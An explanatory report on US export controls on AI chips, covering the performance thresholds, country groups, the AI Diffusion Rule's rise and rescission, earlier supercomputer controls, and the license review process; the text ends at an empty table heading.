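# US export controls on AI chips: their effect on deliveries to allied and third countries, and what they are meant to achieve

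## What does the United States control, and when does a shipment abroad need a license?

US export controls on AI chips determine which foreign buyers may receive the most powerful processors for training and running artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licenses. The rules are part of the much broader Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which also cover goods such as thermal cameras and satellites. BIS began restricting AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. Since then it has extended its license requirements to about 45 countries, to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate and, since November 2026, to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

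The controls' stated purpose is mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) states that China wants advanced chips in order to surpass the militaries of the United States and its allies, and that large AI models can help with weapon design, military planning and logistics. Because chips can reach Chinese users through other countries, BIS also requires licenses for sales to countries with which the United States has no dispute. A company building a data center in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur may therefore have to wait for a US licensing decision.

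### Who makes an AI chip

An AI chip performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time, which make up most of the computation in training or running an AI model. The best known are Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell. Training a leading model takes many chips, so operators mount them in servers, often eight to a machine, and connect hundreds or thousands of servers to work as one large computer. The servers are housed in an AI data center, a building that supplies the electricity and cooling they need.

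Nvidia designs its chips in California but owns no chip factories. Foundries, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, make the chips by printing the design onto silicon wafers. TSMC or a specialist firm then packages the chip, joining the processor to its memory, and tests the result. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, build the finished machines and send them to the customer. A chip can travel from the foundry to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States.

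### Why US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

US jurisdiction over that chip rests on the foreign direct product rule. A foreign-made chip above the performance limits falls under the EAR if it is the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, or if it is made by a plant, or a major piece of plant equipment, that is itself a direct product of US technology or software. The rule is broad mainly because it covers chips made with such equipment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, nobody can produce the most advanced generations of chips without US technology, software and tools, and TSMC's factories use many American machines.

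A controlled chip stays under US rules after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made board or server, according to the National Law Review's (2026) summary of the November 2026 rule. That rule also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as a major development in its own right.

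The United States claims authority over nearly all modern AI chips, but not every shipment of them needs a license. A Taiwanese server maker is subject to US law whether it sells H100s to Tokyo or Kuala Lumpur, though normally only the sale to Kuala Lumpur needs a license.

### Measuring a chip

The EAR sort goods by classification number. Category 3A090 holds advanced chips, 4A090 holds the computers that contain them, and paragraph 3A090.a is for the most powerful chips. The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP):

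TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs about twice as fast, at 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 is also roughly 15,800. Multiplying by bit length prevents a manufacturer from getting a chip under the threshold by quoting its speed in another number format. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

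A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, so the regulation writes the formula as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The speed to take from a data sheet is the one for ordinary dense calculations. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros.

A chip belongs in 3A090.a if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H100 has more than three times that, as does the H200, which has the same processor and more memory. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) describes the category as based on both TPP and performance density, which is TPP per square millimeter of chip. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is still in 3A090.a if its density is 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a buyer could connect many small chips to build an equally powerful computer.

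*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced these criteria in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security had learned that some chips outside its 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

BIS can also add up TPP across chips to set limits for whole data centers. In January 2025 the White House equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, the same as the H100.

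### Destination, ownership and use

An exporter with a chip above the threshold has to check where the chip is going, who owns the buyer, and what the buyer will do with it, because any one of these can make a license necessary.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) groups destinations using the country lists in its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. The lists predate concerns about AI chips, and their official titles still refer to older ones.

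| Country group | Basis of the list | Examples | Effect on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A:5 | Close partners | Japan, Germany, South Korea | No license on account of the destination |
| D:1 | National security | Vietnam, Kazakhstan | License |
| D:4 | Missile technology | Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Pakistan | License |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran | License, plus the headquarters test |

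A country can be on several lists, as China is. The general license requirement does not apply to a country in one of these D groups if it is also in A:5 or a smaller partner list, A:6. Israel, for instance, is in both D:4 and A:6. The United Arab Emirates is an exception to the table. BIS moved it into A:5 in July 2026 but still requires a license for chips unless every recipient is an Emirati government agency or a company on an approved list, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

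Since November 19, 2026, BIS has also required licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which are in none of the D groups. BIS names these countries directly because it considers chips sent there more likely than usual to end up elsewhere, and the Commerce Secretary can add others (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

Whether a shipment needs a license also depends on who owns the buyer. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. Macau is listed separately because it is not in D:5, while Hong Kong counts as China. An exporter therefore needs a license to ship AI chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany, but not to a German company there. A shipment to a German company's office in Shanghai also needs a license,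 because of its destination.

Some exporters apparently overlooked the headquarters test. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, and the industry was unsure what else had lapsed with it. On May 31, 2026 BIS said in guidance that the test had been in force all along. The National Law Review (2026) describes the guidance's reference to voluntary self-disclosure as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

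The regulation covers chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS's position is that this wording has always covered chips that a Chinese company buys, directly or indirectly, even when someone else receives them.

The end-use test depends on how the buyer intends to use the chips. BIS has long restricted exports for uses such as missile programs. It now also requires a license for chips bound for a data center anywhere that gives companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Exporters cannot protect themselves by not asking about the end use, because "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

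BIS also maintains the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license for controlled goods and seldom get one. In September 2025 BIS extended these restrictions to affiliates of listed organizations, then suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. Until then, the Entity List restrictions do not cover affiliates that are not themselves listed, though shipments to them may still need a license under the headquarters test.

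### How BIS treats an application

BIS announces in advance whether it is inclined to grant or refuse a license. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the license unless it finds a reason to refuse. This presumption applies to buyers in the Emirates who are not on the approved list, according to Legal 500. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to persuade BIS to grant a license it would otherwise expect to refuse.

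Case-by-case review falls between the two and is the hardest for applicants to plan around. The chip requirements are part of the EAR's regional stability controls, under which BIS generally considers whether an export could upset a region's military balance, according to eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* as it stood in June 2026. For Malaysia and the other four countries, BIS also considers how well the country runs its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS on enforcement. BIS has not set out the factors for data centers with Chinese customers. Legal 500 takes "case-by-case" to mean that BIS is open to granting licenses. That may be right, but there is no record of decisions yet to test it against.

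The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its policy for reviewing license applications without changing which shipments need a license. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but exporters still needed a license. When a shipment falls under several review policies, BIS applies all of them to the application.

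Some shipments that fall under a license requirement need no application because the EAR contains license exceptions, which any exporter who meets the conditions can use. The most important one for the supply chain is Advanced Compute Manufacturing. It lets private companies that are neither located in the restricted countries nor owned from them receive chips in order to develop, produce or store products. Without it, a server maker in a country where the license requirement applies would need a license even for chips that it only plans to install and send on. BIS kept this exception in November 2026 but abolished two that came with the AI Diffusion Rule. No exceptions apply to the new data-center control unless BIS provides otherwise.

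A validated end user is a buyer that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has vetted in advance, so it can receive agreed goods without a license for each delivery. In 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a version for data centers, meant to cover nearly everything such a site needs, including AI chips. BIS withdrew that version in November 2026, but the general program survives (National Law Review). The approved list for the Emirates works in much the same way.

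### One order, four buyers

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan has 1,000 H200s to sell in December 2026. Their combined TPP is about 15.8 million, and none of the possible buyers is on the Entity List.

If a Japanese company buys the chips for a data center in Japan, the seller needs no license unless the planned use requires one. Japan is in Country Group A:5, and the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement no longer applies. The seller has to find out what checks the data center makes on its customers and warn the buyer that a later change of use could need approval. If the buyer plans to rent more than about three quarters of the chips to a Chinese company, the sale needs a license. If the buyer decides to do so only a year later, the data center's operator has to apply for a license.

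Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, so the destination test applies and the seller needs a license for any buyer, including an American cloud company with a site near Riyadh.

Shipments to Malaysia also require a license because of the destination, but only since November 19, and the buyer's nationality can affect whether one is needed. BIS decides case by case whether to approve shipments to Malaysian companies. Shipments to American companies, or to subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is American, need no license if the supplier reports to BIS each month what it shipped and to whom.

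The Chinese subsidiary in Singapore needs a license under two tests. The headquarters test has applied to it since 2023, when shipping to Singapore did not in itself require a license, and the destination test now applies as well. The subsidiary is unlikely to get one, because the presumption of denial remains for H200-class chips going to companies with a Chinese parent, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The parent company would have a better chance if it ordered the chips for delivery in China, where the January 2026 policy allows case-by-case review. That review covers only exports from the United States, so the chips would first have to be imported there at a 25% duty.

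## How did the rules for third countries come about?

The tests in that example date from different years. BIS added most of them because Chinese companies had found a way around an earlier rule. It added some of the exceptions because an earlier rule had restricted sales to customers the United States wanted to supply. The Commerce Department had already sorted countries by risk in the 1990s, for supercomputers, and ran into problems that have come back with AI chips.

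### Supercomputers in the 1990s

Fast computers worried US officials partly because a country that has already tested nuclear warheads can simulate further tests on a supercomputer, and so improve its weapons with less chance of detection. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), the Commerce Department in 1992 required an export license for any computer faster than 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Two years later it raised the limit to 1,500.

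In January 1996 the department divided the world into four tiers, based on each country's participation in agreements against weapons proliferation, its relations with the United States, and the risk that computers sent there would end up elsewhere. Exports to Tier 1, which included Western Europe, Japan and Canada, needed no license. Exports to Tier 2, which included South America and Southeast Asia, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. For Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, exporters needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 MTOPS for any buyer. Buyers in Tier 4, such as Iran and North Korea, could expect a refusal.

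Computers soon exceeded these limits. Testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000) counted four revisions since 1993. The sixth revision came less than a year later, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). The bureau, now BIS, merged Tier 2 into Tier 1 and let computers of up to 85,000 MTOPS, twelve times the 1996 limit, go to Tier 3 without an individual license. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rules many office machines would have needed a license to be shipped to Moscow or Beijing.

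Some buyers evaded the controls. After the United States refused several licenses, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers for the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing center only after two years of negotiation. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a license, and US officials traced it to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese military. A House committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were also linking slower computers, which they could buy freely, to get the power of restricted ones.

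Successive administrations raised the limits, arguing mainly that foreign companies could supply similar machines, so strict controls cost American companies sales and achieved little. That argument is weaker for AI chips because nearly all of them fall under US jurisdiction, though Chinese companies now make some of their own.

### From China to about 40 countries

BIS's first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to China and to certain organizations on the Entity List. BIS describes these early steps in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS gave military uses and mass surveillance as reasons for the controls. It also restricted the machines that make advanced chips, to limit China's ability to produce its own.

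Within a year BIS had to deal with two weaknesses. First, companies sold chips just outside the performance limits, which led to the present TPP and density tests. Second, Chinese companies could avoid the license requirement for shipments to China by ordering chips through subsidiaries elsewhere, and BIS later cited public reporting that they had done so in a range of countries.

BIS responded in October 2023 with two measures, which took effect on November 17. It extended the license requirement from China to most countries in the three D groups, and it introduced the headquarters test to cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS said it was closing loopholes in the 2022 rules.

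BIS called the added countries destinations "of concern", but it took them from its existing lists, which are not based on evidence that AI chips were being diverted from those countries. The total was about 40 countries, according to Legal 500, and stayed at that level until November 2026.

Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were on none of the lists. All four soon ranked regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The 2023 wording also left it unclear whether a Chinese company could rent, abroad, chips that it could not buy.

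### A faster route for data centers

The 2023 extension affected many customers with no connection to China, such as data centers in Saudi Arabia. BIS therefore opened the validated end user program to data centers in October 2024.

This time, the stated reason was to make sales easier. BIS called data centers vital to AI development around the world and said the United States wanted to support that development while keeping the security risk low. In return, applicants had to accept security conditions. The program did not change the controls on China, which BIS tightened in December by adding high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

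### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published a far more ambitious rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, so the next administration would decide whether to enforce it.

The AI Diffusion Rule was aimed at large numbers of chips going anywhere, whereas earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers from particular recipients. BIS reasoned that training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips working together for months. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. If the United States controlled the location of the largest chip clusters, it could influence where such models were trained and how well their owners protected them. BIS saw some risk of theft or diversion even in allied countries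 with strong export controls.

It therefore required a license for AI chips going to any country, and then eased the requirement by group:

| Group | Countries | Treatment of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favored partners | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | No license for local companies, once the buyer had signed a certificate |
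| Capped countries | All others, including Poland, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states | License normally granted up to a national cap, then refused |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran and 19 others, plus Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

BIS said it chose the 18 partners because their governments had taken measures against the diversion of advanced technology and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies. Both criteria are broad, and several countries in the capped group could have argued that they met them. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18.

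A buyer in a partner country and any parent company also had to be headquartered in one of the 18 partner countries or the United States. A Polish company could not use the exception for its data center in Germany. In the certificate, the buyer promised not to pass the chips on to companies from outside these countries, or to rent such companies enough computing power to train a model above a set size. For buyers receiving 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the exporter had to report the certificate to BIS.

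The rule also included the first US export control on model weights. BIS required a license to export the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more. It exempted published weights and the weights of unpublished models that were less capable than the best published one.

#### What a capped country could receive

Chips could reach a capped country by several routes, each with its own limit. The conversions below use the H100's TPP of about 15,800.

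| Route | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents | Counted toward the national cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million per country, in total, through 2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licenses, after the government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 | Yes |
| National validated end user | Per company and country: 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
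| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one capped country | Depends on the company | No |

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converts the national cap to the same figures, roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 100,000 with assurances. BIS set the cap in TPP, so a country that bought newer, faster chips would have reached it with fewer chips.

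The small-order exception was meant for universities, hospitals and ordinary companies. The exporter had to get a certificate that the buyer was within its yearly limit, but did not have to wait for a license. The limit applied to each buyer across all its suppliers, so a buyer could not get around it by splitting an order.

For an ordinary license, which normally lasted one year, the exporter had to submit a purchase order or another firm contract. BIS then subtracted the chips from the country's cap and planned to publish a running total for each country. Once a country had used up its cap, BIS would refuse further applications.

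The two company authorizations built on the 2024 program for data centers. Universal status allowed companies from the United States and the 18 partners to build data centers almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. Each company had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the partner countries, and could place no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. A company that placed 7% in each of three capped countries would have had only 4% of its total left for the rest of the capped group.

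National status was also open to companies from the capped countries. It allowed them to build computing capacity up to a limit that rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set this limit about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Companies with either status had to meet US government security standards for their chips and data, and vet their staff and suppliers. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips for these companies did not count toward the host country's cap.

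#### An example: Poland

Poland belongs to NATO and the European Union, and companies could ship AI chips there without a license before the rule. Poland was not one of the 18 partners under the rule, which BIS did not enforce.

A university orders 1,500 of them. That is 23.7 million TPP, which fits within the small-order exception and uses none of Poland's cap.

If a Polish cloud company without special status orders 30,000 chips, or 474 million TPP, it needs a license. It would normally get one, but the order uses 60% of Poland's cap for all three years. If a second Polish company also orders 30,000 chips, the remaining 316 million TPP covers only 20,000 of them, and BIS refuses the other 10,000.

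Poland could give the US government assurances about protecting the chips, and BIS could then double the cap. Both orders would fit under the new cap, with room for 40,000 more chips. Alternatively, the second company could apply for national status, which at the end of 2026 would have allowed it about 270,000 H100s in Poland, more than five times the original cap for all buyers without that status combined.

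An American cloud company with universal status would have had a separate limit. If it owned the equivalent of 1 million H100s worldwide, it could have put 70,000 in Poland, also without counting toward the cap. The cap would therefore have limited how much computing power Polish companies could own without first submitting to American security checks, not how much Poland could host. BIS intended this, writing that the allocations would encourage companies to qualify for validated status.

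### The case for the rule and the case against it

In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule was meant to keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries, while still spreading American AI around the world. Spreading it depended partly on remote use. BIS put no new limits on foreigners who used American models through applications or over the internet, so a Polish company that was short of chips could still use the best models.

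BIS also expected the rule to make each generation of models and the largest clusters spread in stages, so that the government could study the risks and developers could work on safeguards before the technology was widespread. Requiring licenses for exports to all countries would let BIS know where the chips were. BIS hoped to make the rule predictable for industry by publishing three years of allocations.

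These arguments depend on foreign buyers having no other supplier. Nvidia and AMD disputed this, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, and said the restrictions could push some countries toward Chinese technology. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they could not necessarily rely on the United States for AI. BIS never enforced the rule, so these predictions can't be checked against sales made under it. But Smith's complaint did not depend on enforcement, since a government planning a data center for 2027 had reason to worry as soon as it saw its cap.

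The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, called the rule "poorly calibrated" in its April 2025 comments and said that BIS had drafted it without accurate data or industry expertise (SIA, 2025). BIS had written that the rule would address only the starkest risks at the frontier of AI and leave most AI technology alone. SIA called this simply incorrect, because the license requirement and the quotas applied to a wide range of mainstream computing products, regardless of how buyers used them.

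Both descriptions are partly true. The caps and exceptions would have let most individual orders through, as BIS said. But the rule covered chips by type, and the same chip can train a frontier model or run a hospital's software. The rule required even a German buyer with no interest in frontier AI to sign a certificate. A bank in Warsaw that wanted 2,000 chips in one year needed a license, and its order counted toward the same cap as everyone else's.

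The European Commission objected to the division of the EU. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the member states were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all of them should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. The division also posed a practical difficulty for the EU's single market, because a company's access to chips would have depended on which member state it had its headquarters in.

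### BIS drops the rule but leaves it on the books

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. President Trump was visiting the Middle East that week, and the countries on his trip were subject to caps. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, had told enforcement officials to ignore the rule until BIS could formally rescind it.

BIS explained its decision by saying that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with regulation. It said the rule would also have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier" status (quoted in Swanson 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*). BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one (statement quoted in Jenner & Block, *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*).

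None of these reasons addresses the problem BIS had cited in January, that chips sold to third countries could end up serving China. BIS dealt with that problem through guidance. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned in a policy statement issued at the same time that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag, a sign that the chips might serve a forbidden military use. BIS also published advice on spotting diversion. The 2022 and 2023 license requirements stayed in force.

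The announcement did not repeal the worldwide license requirement or the caps, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US rules, for another 18 months. BIS wrote in one version of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission and in another that it had "initiated" one.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can then vote to reject it. The Commerce Department argued that it had only begun to rescind the rule and had nothing final to submit. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on May 12, 2026, accepts that argument for the planned rescission. But GAO found that the department's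 decision not to enforce the rule was final, applied to everyone and was itself a rule, so the department should have sent it to Congress.

GAO could not order BIS to enforce the rule, and BIS did not start enforcing it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that this had not changed by the middle of 2026. The law firm Pillsbury observed that companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. An exporter who sent 5,000 H100s to a company in Warsaw without a license in early 2026 would have been violating the regulation as written and relying on a press release for protection from enforcement.

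The rollback also left the status of the headquarters test unclear until BIS issued guidance in May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

### A replacement that never appeared

In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS said it would rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and issue a more streamlined framework for the secure use of American AI technology abroad. On February 26, 2026, it sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. It withdrew the rule on March 13, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows the official docket.

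The draft would have sorted projects by size. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, citing Reuters, describes three levels, measured in Nvidia GB300s, which are much faster than H100s:

- For up to 1,000 chips, exporters could get approval quickly.
- For medium-sized projects, the buyer would need clearance from the Commerce Department before the exporter could apply for a license. It would also have to disclose its business activities and allow American inspectors on the site.
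- For 200,000 chips or more, owned by one organization in one country, the foreign government would have to give security assurances and the operator would have to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

The investment condition was the most controversial part. The United States had reportedly attached a similar one to licenses for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, requiring a dollar of investment in the United States for each dollar spent on local AI infrastructure. Tom's Hardware calculated that applying this requirement elsewhere would have roughly doubled the cost of a project. The condition would also have given licenses a new purpose. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, chips were offered in exchange for security measures, while under the draft the largest buyers would also have had to invest in the United States.

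The withdrawal came without an explanation. A US official told Reuters that the proposal had only been an early draft. That is hard to reconcile with the docket, where BIS had listed it as a final rule. Agencies normally send final rules for review shortly before publishing them. Tom's Hardware suspected disagreement within the government over how to weigh security against American influence in the AI market.

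The Bureau of Industry and Security promised a general framework in May 2025 but in the meantime changed the rules country by country. In January 2026 it relaxed its review policy for H200-class chips going to China, and in July it eased the requirements for the United Arab Emirates. Buyers in these two countries knew which rules applied to them, while other governments were still waiting for the framework.

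### The formal end of the rule

BIS finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, as part of the rule on remote access. In the new text, BIS says that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rescission removed the worldwide license requirement, the caps and the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight note.

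In its announcement, BIS said the new rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency does not usually describe its own regulation like that, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the phrase as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule at all.

The new approach separates countries that the AI Diffusion Rule had treated alike. That rule would have capped Poland and Malaysia at 50,000 H100-equivalents each. Neither has a cap now, but most exports to Malaysia need a license and most exports to Poland do not. BIS now singles out third countries partly based on what it believes happens to chips there, whereas in 2023 it reused the old missile and security lists.

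The November rule is stricter in one respect. WilmerHale points out that its threshold for data centers with Chinese customers, 12 million TPP, is less than half the 26.9 million that a buyer could receive under the old small-order exception, and expects more companies to cross it. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the old one limited how many chips a buyer without Chinese owners could receive in a year, while the new one limits how much computing power a data center may provide to Chinese companies. The new limit does not apply to data centers without such customers, whatever their size.

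| Date | Step | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | Commerce Department sorts countries into four tiers for supercomputer exports | Weapons proliferation and diversion |
| January 2001 | Sixth revision raises the Tier 3 limit to 85,000 MTOPS | Rapid advances in computing |
| October 2022 | BIS requires licenses for AI chips going to China | Military modernization and surveillance |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the requirement to about 40 countries and adds the headquarters test | Loopholes in the 2022 rules |
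| October 2024 | BIS opens the validated end user program to data centers | Support for AI development abroad under secure conditions |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Keep frontier training in the United States and allied countries |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule | Burden on industry and harm to foreign relations |
| February–March 2026 | BIS submits a replacement for review, then withdraws it | A more streamlined framework; no reason for the withdrawal |
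| May 2026 | BIS confirms that the headquarters test still applies | Uncertainty about which requirements remained |
| November 2026 | BIS rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, adds five countries and restricts remote access | Diversion, and Chinese use of data centers in third countries |

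## How does a license requirement delay a delivery?

A license requirement holds up shipments from the day it takes effect, before BIS has reviewed any applications. In November 2026 BIS extended its controls to more of the chips that Samsung and TSMC make for Chinese customers. Both companies halted some shipments while they waited for licenses, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. A server maker with an order from a Malaysian company now has to wait as well. The length of the wait depends on which departments review the application, whether they agree, and how quickly the seller and the buyer accept any conditions.

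### From filing to decision

The company that wants to ship the chips files an application describing the chips, their intended use and everyone involved in the sale. The time limits in *Part 750* of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rules on license applications, start when BIS registers the application by entering it in its electronic system. BIS can return an application that has serious gaps, and if the company files again, the time limits start over.

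BIS has nine days for a first review of a license application. It can approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse it, or return it because the shipment needs no license. Otherwise it refers the application to other departments. AI chips fall under the regional stability controls, which mainly concern the State and Defense Departments. The Energy Department concentrates on nuclear proliferation but may review any application.

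Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, an interagency body whose chair decides. A department that objects to the chair's decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the president.

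| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First review by BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations from other departments | 30 | 39 |
| Decision by the Operating Committee's chair | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Vote of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Vote of the Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

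The periods add up to the 90 days in which BIS must resolve an application or send it to the president. Few cases should take that long, because BIS should have every recommendation by day 39 if there is no dispute.

The seller may still wait longer than 90 days, because some days do not count toward that limit. The count pauses while the applicant answers questions or considers proposed conditions. It can also pause while US officials check the buyer on site, or while the State Department obtains a promise from the buyer's government about how the buyer will use the goods.

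Suppose a seller applies to send 1,000 H200s to a company in Malaysia. The departments raise no objection, but they ask who owns the buyer, and the seller takes 12 days to find out. BIS then proposes regular inspections of the data center, and the buyer's lawyers need three weeks to agree. If BIS uses the full 39 days for its own part, the seller gets the license after 72 days, but only 39 of them count toward the limit.

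Refusing a license takes longer. BIS has to notify the applicant and give its reasons, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its decision, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

The procedure protects applicants from delays by other departments better than from delays by BIS. If the Defense Department does not answer in time, the case goes ahead without it, but if BIS has not decided by day 90, the seller does not automatically get a license and still cannot ship. The dispute procedure also depends on the committees meeting. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Warren asked the Commerce Department whether the committees were meeting regularly.

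A license covers only the goods, uses and parties described in the application. The buyer can move to another address in the same country without a new license, but if another company takes over the project before the chips arrive, the seller will normally need a replacement license.

### How long applications take

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives average license processing times in its *Annual Report to Congress*. SIA, the chipmakers' association, has collected processing times from its members, which include Intel and AMD, and used them in a complaint to the Commerce Department. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation, describes the results.

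There are also two surveys of exporters. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published one as *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, ran the other, which Zheng describes in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*. For AI chips alone, there is little more than a remark by Nvidia about its H200 licenses for China, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026).

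| Source | Period | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
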